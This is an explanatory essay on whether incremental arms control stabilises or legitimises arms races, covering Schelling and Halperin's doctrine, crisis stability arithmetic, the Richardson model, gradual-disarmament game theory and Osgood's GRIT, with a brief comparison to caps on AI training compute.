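# Incremental arms control: does it stabilise an arms race or legitimise it?

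## What do arms control and disarmament each try to do?

Incremental arms control limits weapons a piece at a time. Rival states agree to cap one kind of missile, stop one kind of test, or scrap a share of their weapons, and leave the rest of their forces unrestricted. Strategists have argued since about 1960 over whether this does any good. Supporters hold that a well-chosen partial limit makes war less likely even when both rivals keep enormous arsenals. Critics answer that it gives the rivals permission to build up to the limit and makes them look responsible while they do it. Some of these critics want comprehensive disarmament instead, while others want no agreement at all because they think a hostile state will exploit any agreement.

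### Arms races and the security dilemma

The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* defines an arms race as two potential enemies adding more or better weapons in response to each other. Two states that arm at the same time for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. In the extreme case, the Cold War, the American stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 1,000 in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967, although a much smaller and cheaper arsenal would probably have deterred a Soviet attack just as well.

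Governments can end up in an arms race without wanting a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer leave other states less safe, whether or not it intends to (Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). In *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, Larsen (2009) describes how rivals that distrust each other interpret news of each other's military programmes in the worst light. Each responds to a new programme with one of its own, the other side interprets that response in the same way, and tension rises with the stockpiles.

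Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, wrote in 1961 that arms races "arise as the result of political conflicts" and "are kept alive by them" (quoted in Krepon 2012, *Hedley Bull*). He still thought that some kinds and deployments of weapons make a decision to go to war more likely than others do. If political hostility drives the race, an arms control measure such as a limit on missiles cannot end it, but may keep it from taking its most dangerous forms.

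### The turn of 1960 and 1961

Disarmament means reducing weapons with the goal of eliminating them. In its most ambitious form, general and complete disarmament, all states would give up all armed forces beyond those they need for order at home. Arms control means that rivals limit the number, type or use of their weapons, by agreement or tacitly, and it may leave large arsenals in place. A cut in missiles can count as either, depending on whether the negotiators aim to eliminate the weapons eventually.

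The distinction is fairly recent. In the 1950s diplomats talked mostly about disarmament and made no progress. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed plans for general and complete disarmament, but arranged the steps in an order they knew the other side would refuse, according to Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington (Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019)). A 1958 conference in Geneva on preventing surprise attack also failed, but it led a group of American academics to work on a different problem: how to make two hostile nuclear forces less dangerous to each other while both continued to exist.

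Much of their early work appeared together in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Its guest editor, the mathematician Donald Brennan, described arms control as "a cooperative or multilateral approach to armament policy", which covered how many weapons a state has, what kind they are, and how it develops, deploys and uses them. Brennan's concept allowed an increase in some weapons if it made both sides safer. The cooperation did not have to be written down. Brennan's examples include the then-new agreement to keep weapons out of the Antarctic, the unarmed border between the United States and Canada, and the belligerents' not using gas in the Second World War. Brennan even counted cuts that one side makes alone in the hope that the other will follow. Other writers define arms control more narrowly. *Arms Control and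 Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, though it accepts a lone first step if the aim is to start an exchange.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the most radical essay in the issue (Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of the 1960 text). He began by arguing that military technology had itself become a main cause of danger, because it gave an advantage to whoever struck first and left leaders minutes to decide. Both superpowers would gain from reducing that advantage, having fewer false alarms, not being dragged into war by a third country, and forgoing military purchases that would cancel each other out. They could pursue these shared interests without trusting each other. Schelling thought that ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass despite loathing each other, might have understood this better than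 modern diplomats.

If safety depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, a good agreement protects retaliatory weapons, including the enemy's. Such an agreement is not a step towards abolishing them, and disarmers found this conclusion hard to accept. Schelling complained that people defended almost every limited measure as a "step toward" disarmament. He wanted them to judge each measure by whether it made the military balance more stable, which would have little to do with whether it increased or reduced the number of weapons.

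In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a younger colleague at Harvard, turned the argument into a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. Members of the incoming Kennedy administration had copies within weeks of the inauguration, as Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, records. The book gives arms control three aims:

- to avoid a war that neither side wants;
- to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition;
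- to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes.

None of these aims requires fewer weapons. A government may make war less likely by buying submarines that an enemy cannot find, since an enemy who cannot destroy the retaliatory force has less reason to attack. A war may be less destructive if both sides hold back weapons they own, as they did with gas. Rivals can cut costs by forgoing a new system while keeping all their old ones, although the founders were doubtful about the savings. Brennan reported a common view among specialists that arms control would cost more than existing policy, because inspection would cost more than the small amount saved. The aims can therefore conflict, and a treaty that serves one may do nothing for another.

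Schelling and Halperin concluded that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy "should be substantially the same". Bull, whose *The Control of the Arms Race* came out in the same year, shared much of this outlook, but his list of aims was slightly different. According to Larsen, Bull wanted arms control to strengthen international security, free economic resources, and stop states from preparing for war, which he considered morally wrong. The moral aim matters because two states with thousands of well-protected missiles each could meet all of Schelling and Halperin's aims and still be preparing for war every day. Many disarmers thought the new doctrine allowed this, and according to Larsen they regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

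### Disarmament, stability and advantage

The doctrine of 1961 competed with another view of nuclear risk, even in the thinking of Schelling, its best-known author. In July of that year, with the Soviet Union threatening the Western position in Berlin, he sent Kennedy a memorandum on how to use nuclear weapons there. Schelling argued that they should be used to frighten the Soviet leadership with the risk of a wider war, and that the destruction of any particular target would be incidental. Gavin compares this memorandum with *Strategy and Arms Control* and finds two conflicting goals: to remove risk from the nuclear balance and to exploit that risk for bargaining. American policy pursued both. An agreement that looks like cooperation may therefore also be a way to compete.

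*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) gives the fullest account of these mixed motives. It builds on Jervis's remark that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. Maurer finds three such theories in use, each giving agreements a different purpose.

People who seek disarmament tend to blame arms races on groups inside the state, above all the military-industrial complex, which profits from confrontation and accustoms leaders and citizens to violence. They value a treaty less for the missiles it removes than for weakening the institutions and habits that sustain the weapons. Because that weakening takes decades, they often accept a narrow agreement as a beginning. Many of them praised the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, even though it bound only two countries and covered only land-based missiles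 with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

People who seek stability object to weapons that reward an attacker or threaten the other side's means of retaliation, because such weapons push both governments to shoot first in a crisis. They think a good agreement restricts those weapons and leaves the safer ones alone. Maurer observes that advocates of stability usually want a permanent solution to the whole technical problem and distrust partial measures. Schelling's 1960 essay only partly fits this description, because it defends limited measures if each is justified on its own merits.

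The search for advantage rests on the belief that particular states cause wars because of their ideology, institutions or ambitions. On this view, peace depends on keeping the peaceable states stronger, and a treaty is a tool for doing so, to be dropped when it stops working. Supporters of this approach may use a treaty to delay a competition until conditions suit them better, or to push a rival into a field where it is weak. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon in 1969 that an agreement with Moscow could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

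A single treaty can combine all three purposes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 at first allowed each superpower two sites for defences against missiles. American officials who thought such defences dangerous in anyone's hands supported it as a lasting restraint. Pentagon leaders who thought the United States would one day build the best defences also supported it, because Congress would not yet pay for a large system and the treaty would hold the Soviets back in the meantime. By the 1980s disarmers had adopted it as a foundation for deep cuts in offensive missiles. Whether the treaty "worked" depends on which of these groups is judging it. Historical evidence does not settle which of the underlying theories is right either. Interwar disarmament talks failed to prevent the Second World War, while the superpowers kept vast arsenals and avoided war with each other for four decades,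 and each school can explain both facts.

### Ceilings, bans and cuts

Incremental limits come in at least three kinds, and an argument about one may not hold for another.

A ceiling sets a maximum number of weapons. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to hold their ballistic missile launchers at existing levels, so neither had to give any up.

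A ban on one activity forbids something the parties do, or might do, but need not limit the weapons they own. The standard example is a ban on nuclear tests, which Brennan classed as "arms limitation" rather than disarmament. According to Brennan, its main purpose was to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries.

A staged cut reduces the number of weapons, usually over several years and with the intention of making further cuts later. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 30 to 40 per cent.

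Many agreements combine arms control and disarmament. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan cut their battleship fleets to fixed ratios, capped the tonnage of the ships, and stopped new construction for ten years.

Each kind of limit can turn out to restrain very little. A ceiling has no effect if negotiators set it at or above what the parties already meant to build (a permissive ceiling). A ban may cover something no one much wanted to do; Brennan called the Antarctic agreement "rather insubstantial". A cut may fall on weapons that were due for scrap. Every partial limit also leaves something unrestricted, so rivals can move their money and talent there (diverted competition).

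Schelling also noticed that the more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more likely it is to favour one side. A government may therefore refuse each small measure on its own, even if it would accept a broad package in which the biases roughly cancel. Brennan likewise thought comprehensive schemes were safer and better matched to what states need, but much harder to negotiate. The case for incremental measures has therefore rested partly on what governments will agree to.

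### What "legitimises" can mean

In the 1970s, the Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal criticised the superpowers on the grounds that arms control legitimises an arms race. This criticism contains three separate claims.

One claim is that an arms control agreement permits growth the parties had already planned and gives it the legitimacy of a treaty. Maurer reports a version of this claim from critics who say that negotiations simply ratify the existing balance. To test it, a historian needs the parties' building plans from before the signature, a record of what they built afterwards, and an estimate of what they would have built without an agreement, which is the hardest of the three to obtain.

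Another claim is that an arms control agreement makes a weapon, or the state that owns it, seem lawful and normal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is open to this charge because it divides its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The evidence on this claim is in law and language rather than production figures: what officials say the treaty entitles them to, how other governments respond, and whether governments stop having to defend a weapon they once had to justify.

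The remaining claim is that a signed treaty weakens political pressure for disarmament, because people who would have demanded more conclude that someone is dealing with the problem and stop campaigning. *Arms Control and Arms Race* records the complaint that arms control "encourages false hopes" and wastes effort, though the critics it refers to mostly fear that a country will lower its defences, whereas disarmers fear that it will stop disarming. Both versions of the claim are about what people think and do, so testing them requires opinion surveys, experiments, and the history of protest movements and legislatures.

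Any of the three can be true without the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its recognised nuclear states to work towards reductions, so it could make their possession of nuclear weapons respectable without authorising any new warheads. A ceiling far above every state's plans might permit everything they intend to build without misleading anyone. A treaty can also stabilise and legitimise at once, by making a crisis safer and a large arsenal more acceptable, and then the dispute is over which effect matters more.

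### From missiles to computing power

The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them. People compare a cap on training compute with a cap on missiles because both would bind rivals who are afraid of falling behind, and because both limit something an inspector might hope to count, whether launchers in a field or specialised chips in a data centre. Gavin asks what the United States and China could learn from the nuclear rivalry about managing new technologies, and doubts that the Cold War offers as clear a model as its admirers suppose.

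## Why might a partial limit make a rivalry safer?

Two governments that both prefer peace can still fight a nuclear war. If each thinks the other may be about to attack, and each expects to do much better by firing first than by firing second, waiting looks reckless to both. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis regards the attention that Schelling and the other writers of 1960 gave it as their central contribution.

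A rivalry has crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It has arms-race stability when neither side has a strong reason to build more because of what the other has or may build.

### Weapons that reward the attacker

In the 1950s the American retaliatory force consisted mainly of bombers, which stood unprotected on a few bases. Studies at the time suggested that a Soviet raid too small for the radar line to identify might destroy them on the ground. An enemy has reason to attack such a force first, and its owner has reason to use it before losing it. Schelling told this history in a 1985 essay, reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *A New Cold War?* (2018). He recalled that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress he would rather the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened underground silos than leave them exposed above ground. Soviet leaders with protected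 missiles could wait in a crisis without fear of losing them to a first strike.

Silos stopped protecting missiles well once engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target (MIRV). Suppose each side's only weapons are 100 missiles in silos, and the attacker sends two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo, both fail 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the pair destroys it 96 per cent of the time.

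| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos the attacker can target | 50 | 100 |
| Missiles destroyed, on average | 48 | 96 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 80 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 52 | 4 |

Both sides start with 100 missiles. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker disarms itself and still faces 52 missiles, whereas with ten warheads per missile it nearly disarms the victim and keeps four-fifths of its own force. A treaty that counted only missiles would treat both cases the same.

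Cutting the number of missiles does not help much. If two sides with ten-warhead missiles go down to 50 each, the attacker fires ten, destroys 48 and keeps 40, while the victim has two missiles to retaliate with instead of the four it would have had before the cut. A limit of one warhead per missile does far more. The attacker must then use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so no improvement in accuracy can let it destroy more than it uses. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the Reagan years, proposed this shift to single-warhead missiles, under a ceiling of perhaps 500.

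The same example shows why the founders of arms control worried about missile defences. A defence that 1,000 warheads would easily overwhelm might cope with the 40 on the victim's last four missiles after a first strike, which makes striking first more attractive. According to Schelling, this reasoning, and the expectation that each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences, led the Johnson administration to propose talks in 1966, and it became the basis of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

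The arithmetic leaves out two important things. First, a government that detects incoming warheads can launch its missiles before they arrive, so that the attacker hits empty silos. This prospect may deter an attack, but it also leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, and Time describes how such mutual fear could turn a crisis into a catastrophe. Second, both superpowers also had submarines, which an enemy could not find at short notice. Schelling thought MIRVs on submarines were just an economical way to package warheads. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that nobody seriously believed either side's ability to retaliate was so doubtful that a first strike would be attractive in any imaginable crisis. If he was right, the silo problem was real but much less dangerous by 1985 than the table suggests.

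### Known numbers and the Richardson model

A limit can also help because each side learns what weapons the other has. Without reliable counts, distrustful rivals assume the worst and arm accordingly. Schelling's 1960 essay listed uncertainty about an enemy's present and future weapons among the worst effects of new technology. He suggested that the Americans and Russians might build observation posts on each other's soil. He did not think openness was always good, however, since a mobile missile is safe only while its location is secret.

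The standard model of an arms race makes it possible to see how much this matters. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began working on it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out as two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. Each country adds arms in response to the other's (the reaction terms, k and l) and slows down as its own arms become a burden (the fatigue terms, a and b). It also arms at a constant rate out of grievance (g and h). If a × b is greater than k × l, the two arsenals level off. If a × b is smaller and both countries have grievances, the arsenals grow without limit. Levelling off is arms-race stability in the mathematical sense. It differs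 from crisis stability, since two arsenals could settle at fixed levels and still be vulnerable enough to tempt an attack.

Two identical countries with a fatigue term of 1, a grievance term of 50 weapons a year and a reaction term of 0.8 will each stop building at 250 weapons, because 0.8 × 250 + 50 = 250. If neither can see the other's arsenal, and each assumes it is 50% larger than it is, they will respond to each real weapon as if it were 1.5 weapons. This raises the effective reaction term to 1.2, and there is no longer any level at which they stop building, even though only the quality of their information has changed.

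A cap of 200 weapons stops the growth in both cases, but the remaining pressure to build differs. If each side has reliable counts, each would like to add about 10 weapons a year at the cap. If each still suspects that the other has 300, each would like to add 90 a year, and building resumes at that rate as soon as the treaty lapses. A cap of 300 has no effect on the well-informed pair, who would have stopped at 250 anyway. The cap works by limiting the number of weapons to which the rival reacts. It leaves the grievance unchanged, and it changes the reaction only if the treaty also brings in inspectors.

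Some limits may directly reduce how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Arms Race Was Fed by More Than Just the Need* quotes an argument by Ivan Oelrich in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A country that aims its warheads at cities needs only enough for the enemy cities worth hitting, however many weapons the enemy builds, but if it aims at the enemy's weapons, it needs more warheads as the enemy's arsenal grows. Restricting the weapons that can destroy silos should therefore slow the arms race as well as make crises less dangerous.

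The evidence that real governments behaved like this is mixed. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He found support in the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. But one would expect the same growth if each country's arms industry simply pushed for more every year and ignored the enemy. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited statistical evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas thought the action-reaction account close to false and traced weapons programmes to domestic causes. Gavin cites an official American history, based on still-classified documents, which largely ruled out arms racing as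 an explanation of what the superpowers deployed.

These findings weaken one part of the case for limits. If the reaction term is close to zero, capping the rival's force does little to reduce a government's wish to build, and negotiators will struggle to get it to accept a cap below its plans. A cap it did accept would still hold the numbers down. Smith attributes a more hopeful variant to Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator. Where military technology brings increasing returns, an arms race may settle at more than one level, and an agreement could move both countries from a high level to a low one, where they would then stay.

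### Forecasts and channels

Weapons take years to design and build, so governments respond to what they expect a rival to have as well as to what it has now. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, makes this point in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao, 2021). A government that can predict the other side's forces may not need to prepare for every possibility. Dunn judges the record mixed, but thinks predictability probably dampened the Soviet-American competition. His best example is the ABM Treaty, which for three decades spared each side from planning for a large missile defence that might appear in ten years' time. He argues that since the treaty ended, the lack of limits on American missile defence has contributed to Russian and Chinese work on new weapons that might get past it.

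A government cannot promise to be predictable and also keep the option of surprising its rival with a new technology. MIRVs show how keeping that option can go wrong. Both superpowers wanted them to ensure that enough warheads would get through, a ban would have been hard to verify, and both deployed them. Dunn and colleagues note that neither gained a significant advantage and that both may have ended up less secure against a first strike.

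Talks and agreements also keep officials in contact. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer ordered an American U-2 reconnaissance plane shot down, against Moscow's wishes. Jervis reports that the incident helped convince Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. A direct line to the other capital cannot prevent such an act, but it lets leaders explain it before the other side responds. The United States later signed agreements on crisis communications with both the Soviet Union and China.

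Arms control talks can make a rivalry safer even when they fail. Preparing for the unsuccessful 1958 conference on surprise attack forced American officials to work out what they feared, and they concluded that the problem was the vulnerability of their own retaliatory force. The United States then replaced the exposed, slow-fuelling Atlas missile with Minuteman missiles and built the Polaris submarines. Schelling writes in Foreign Affairs that unilateral action solved this problem for a time without any help from arms control. That counts against crediting treaties with the stability of the 1960s, although the ideas behind the new weapons came partly from people preparing to negotiate.

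Rivals can show restraint without a treaty. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the nuclear powers had stopped testing without any written agreement, and he thought each was holding back partly because it expected the other to resume if it did. Whether rivals can build on such restraint to reach large reductions depends on more than the military balance.

### Schelling's complaint

Schelling had helped to start the arms control effort, but by 1985 he regarded the ABM Treaty of 1972 as its last success. Since then, he wrote, American negotiators had had no coherent theory of what arms control was for. Negotiations that were supposed to restrain the arms race had become a reason to buy weapons. The United States was planning to buy 50 large MX missiles mainly, as far as he could tell, to show that it was determined to match the Soviets in every category.

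Schelling blamed much of this on "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers", a phrase Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He complained that nobody had ever given him a convincing reason to prefer smaller numbers, apart from saving money. People who wanted to eliminate the weapons had a reason to reduce their numbers, but hardly anyone who took arms control seriously wanted to eliminate them. He proposed a different test, that a good retaliatory weapon should be "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption". This means that an enemy cannot destroy it in a first strike, and its owner cannot use it to destroy the enemy's retaliatory force.

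Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, examined a proposal to freeze the size of both stockpiles and pointed out that the two sides might still be free to improve the weapons they had. In the silo example, if each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads at each of 100 silos leave 25 missiles. If improvements raise that chance to 80 per cent, only four survive, even though neither side has added a missile. Rothenberg also showed that equal cuts can have unequal effects, because the two forces contain different mixtures of weapons that depend on each other in different ways.

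Time describes a cut proposed in the early 1980s that could have made things worse. The United States would have had at most ten missile submarines at sea at once, down from 25 to 30, so an enemy that got better at hunting submarines would have had far fewer to find. The same essay faults the SALT treaties for limiting launchers just as the warheads on them multiplied.

Krepon agrees with Schelling about the weapons but defends limits on their numbers. He argues that other countries can judge from the totals whether the nuclear powers are moving in a safer direction, and that visible reductions help to hold the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. This argument is political, and Schelling's test does not cover it. Krepon also points out that 1985 was a poor time to write off arms control, since two years later Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

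### Can anyone sort the weapons?

Schelling's test assumes that experts can tell a stabilising weapon from a destabilising one, but his own 1960 essay gives many reasons to doubt this. A reconnaissance satellite can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. A missile submarine is likely to survive an attack, but it can also get close enough to strike without warning. Extreme accuracy seems to help an attacker, but it can also make a mobile missile practical. Schelling warned that experts would disagree about such things, and that by the time negotiators had agreed on exactly what to ban, new evidence might show that the ban was a mistake.

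The Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe in the 1970s, is the most troublesome example. In earlier talks, the Americans suggested that stability required mobile, less vulnerable missiles with lighter payloads. The SS-20 fitted this description so well that Soviet officials could present it as a product of the arms control process. But it frightened the Western allies, and Gavin blames its deployment for the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

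One reply is to stop sorting weapons by type and ask what a whole force can do, given where its weapons are and what they face. Ten warheads on one missile invite attack if the missile is in a known silo, but not if it is on a hidden submarine. Interceptors around a city weaken the other side's retaliation, while the same interceptors around a missile field protect a retaliatory force. This approach works as analysis but is hard to write into a treaty. Schelling supposed that the ABM Treaty left so little room for defending missile silos partly because such defences might be upgraded to cover cities, and partly because the public would have disliked a rule that protected air force property but not people.

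Few strategists of any school would argue for an exposed missile that takes a long time to fuel, and Rothenberg expected that a plan to retire such "soft" weapons would steady the balance even if it shifted relative strength. The objection therefore seems strong against any fixed list of good and bad weapons, but weaker when someone can calculate how a particular limit would affect surviving forces. It remains strong where the danger is political. The SS-20, for example, might pass a test about surviving a first strike and still convince West Germans that the United States would abandon them.

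### What the theory assumes about war

In stability theory, the two rivals are interchangeable. Both want security, neither wants war, and the danger comes from their weapons. Jervis accepts that weapons could cause a war that neither side wants, but calls the focus on vulnerable weapons "excessively mechanistic". States go to war over territory, dominance and ideology, and he finds it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off at once if they could have returned to the prewar situation. People who seek advantage from arms control believe that aggressive states cause wars. If they are right, making the enemy's missiles less vulnerable may be poor policy.

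Jervis also finds a gap in the usual definition of crisis stability, which compares striking first with striking second but leaves out how well a government expects to do if peace lasts. In an invented example, a government values continued peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering the first blow at −100. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. A treaty that protects both sides' missiles might lower the value of striking first to −95, which would raise the threshold to 95 per cent. But if the government expects its position to decay so badly that it values peace at −40, the threshold without the treaty falls to 33 per cent. Arms control can change the values of striking first and of being struck first. The value of peace depends mostly on politics, though a rival's build-up can lower it.

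Too much stability might cause trouble, because if neither side can credibly threaten all-out nuclear war, either may feel freer to start a smaller one. This effect is known as the stability-instability paradox. Schelling and Halperin recognised it in 1961 and thought the risk could be worth accepting. Jervis is less worried than many critics, because nuclear powers know that any fighting between them might get out of control. He adds that this fear keeps leaders cautious, and that they would feel free to provoke a crisis if it were perfectly safe.

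Gavin, writing in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2026, concludes that there is little historical evidence that strategic stability is needed to prevent surprise attacks and accidental wars. The early strategists feared such wars because of what they believed about Pearl Harbor and 1914. But for months before Pearl Harbor, Washington had taken a diplomatic line that both it and Tokyo knew made war likely, and most historians now attribute the First World War to political decisions rather than railway timetables. Britain and France also ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other.

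That is a fair criticism of the history, but it is weaker against the theory, because nobody in 1914 or 1941 had to decide within half an hour whether to launch a nuclear force or lose it. The case for crisis stability has to rest mainly on reasoning about the weapons, since there has been no nuclear exchange to learn from.

Gavin's point about allies is harder to answer. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against larger Soviet conventional forces, and that promise was believable only if the United States might use nuclear weapons first. Fully accepting mutual vulnerability would have undermined the promise and might have led West Germany to seek its own bomb. American governments therefore kept seeking a nuclear advantage even while they signed treaties based on stability. The dispute over Berlin eased in 1963 through a political bargain in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear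 and Moscow dropped its demands on the city. The United States was then far ahead in nuclear weapons, which is unsafe according to stability theory.

Gavin thinks political accommodation has to come before limits on technology, and the historian James Cameron likewise wants leaders to make arms control part of a broader political settlement. Jervis leaves more room for technical measures. If relations are bad enough, war can come even when neither side's missiles are vulnerable, and if they are good enough, vulnerability doesn't matter, just as Britain did not worry about an American attack on its forces. Between these extremes are governments that distrust each other deeply but do not want to fight, and a limit on weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first could prevent a war between them.

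## Can small steps build up to large reductions?

Two governments may both want much smaller arsenals and still refuse to cut them all at once, because whichever disarms while the other cheats will be at its rival's mercy. Schelling complained when people defended every limited measure as a step towards disarmament, but he also gave the classic reason why steps might work. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), he imagines two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Neither gives first, because both can see that the other could then keep the money. If they divide the million into a series of small contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one contribution at a time.

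Dividing the sum also gives each donor more to lose by cheating. A donor who holds back the tenth contribution saves a little money but loses all the other's later contributions, whereas one who cheats on a single payment of a million loses nothing. This would be true even if the two donors knew each other's minds perfectly. Rivals who do not may also need small bargains for practice, as Schelling put it, so that each can show that it understands the value of trust and see that the other does too.

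### One hundred weapons, a few at a time

Suppose two rivals could each scrap 100 units of weapons. Each side gains 1 for every unit that both scrap. A side that keeps a unit while its rival scraps one gains 3 in that round, but the rival then stops cooperating for good. If they try to scrap all 100 at once, each side would gain 100 by complying and 300 by cheating, so the agreement fails.

Now suppose the sides cut 25 units first, then 18.75, then 14.06, with each cut three quarters of the one before, and each side values next round's gains at 90 per cent of this round's. The next cut is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 times as much as the present one, and the cut after that 0.675² times as much. For each unit of the present cut, continuing brings 1 + 0.675 + 0.675² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.675), or about 3.08, which is slightly more than the 3 that cheating brings.

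| Round | Cut | Total scrapped | Value of continuing | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | 25.0 | 76.9 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 14.06 | 57.8 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 10.55 | 68.4 | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 94.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The total approaches 100 but cannot reach it. If both sides know that a certain cut will be the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating on it, so both will cheat. Cheating on the cut before it then forfeits no future cooperation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier cut, back to the first. Four equal cuts of 25 fail for this reason. Halving the cut each time also fails, because continuing is then worth only about 1.8 per unit. Slower sequences are safer. If the rivals first cut 10 units and make each later cut nine tenths of the one before, continuing is worth 5.3 per unit, but after ten rounds they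 have scrapped only 65.

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Lockwood and Thomas work out the general case and name disarmament as one application. In their model, neither player can take back cooperation, just as a government may find it hard to rebuild a complex weapon it has destroyed. Both a cut and a successful cheat bring benefits in every later round, so they compare as they do in the example, where each side loses 2 by scrapping a unit and gains 3 when its rival scraps one. By their formula, the fastest sustainable sequence starts with a cut of 25.9 units, and each later cut is 2/(0.9 × 3), or 0.741, times the one before.

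By the same formula, no sequence of cuts holds if the two sides value next round's gains at two thirds of this round's or less. Even if they value them at 90 per cent, no sequence holds when the gain from cheating is 10 per unit instead of 3. Making the cuts smaller cannot help, because it reduces the reward for keeping the bargain along with the reward for breaking it. Schelling's device therefore works for rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time and are moderately tempted to cheat, but not when one successful cheat would decide the whole contest.

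Even patient rivals may stop before they reach the best level of cuts. The example assumes that the last unit scrapped is worth as much as the first. Lockwood and Thomas show that if the benefit of further mutual cuts instead shrinks smoothly to nothing near the best level, cooperation levels off below that level. In one of their cases, players who value the next round at 80 per cent of the present one get only 80 per cent of the way. Near the best level, the two sides gain little by cutting further together, but each would still gain as much as before by letting the other cut alone. The shortfall disappears only as players value the future almost as much as the present.

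In this model, players disarm slowly because they cannot reverse their cuts. A player who cannot rebuild can punish a cheat only by refusing further cuts. If both could rebuild, sufficiently patient players could make the whole cut at once, because each could threaten to undo it. Lockwood and Thomas find that a small amount of reversibility helps overall, since the threat of harsher punishment outweighs the extra temptation to cheat. A warhead in storage might then support more cooperation than a destroyed one. But a stored warhead also makes breakout easier, and the model leaves out the possibility that a war starts before the punishment can take effect.

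These results depend on each side noticing cheating promptly. If a side discovers cheating one round late, the cheater in the first example gains 3 per unit on the present cut and 3 per unit on the next, together worth about 5 per unit of the present cut, and the sequence collapses. A slower sequence would survive, with cuts that start at about 9 units and shrink by about 9 per cent a round.

A state that has been cheated must also be willing to stop cooperating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is so anxious to protect the process that it seldom acts on violations and keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. The charge is sweeping, but where it is true, the punishment needed to sustain a series of reductions is missing, and a state that cheats can gain in round after round.

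### Osgood's unilateral first move

The rivals in the example could also both keep all their weapons. If each expects the other to scrap nothing, it would be 2 worse off by scrapping a unit alone, so neither does. The arithmetic does not show how two hostile governments get from there to the outcome in the table.

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that one side should begin without waiting for an agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he suggested that reciprocal build-up might also work in reverse. He set out the method in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT).

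A government using GRIT first declares that it intends to reduce tension. It announces each conciliatory step before taking it, explains that the step is part of this policy, and invites the other side to respond, without prescribing how. It then carries out the step as announced. It keeps going for a considerable time even if no response comes, and even if a crisis breaks out elsewhere, because Osgood expected suspicious opponents to dismiss a single gesture as a trick. The government can take larger steps if the other side reciprocates. If the other side exploits a step, the government resists that move but leaves the general offer open. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

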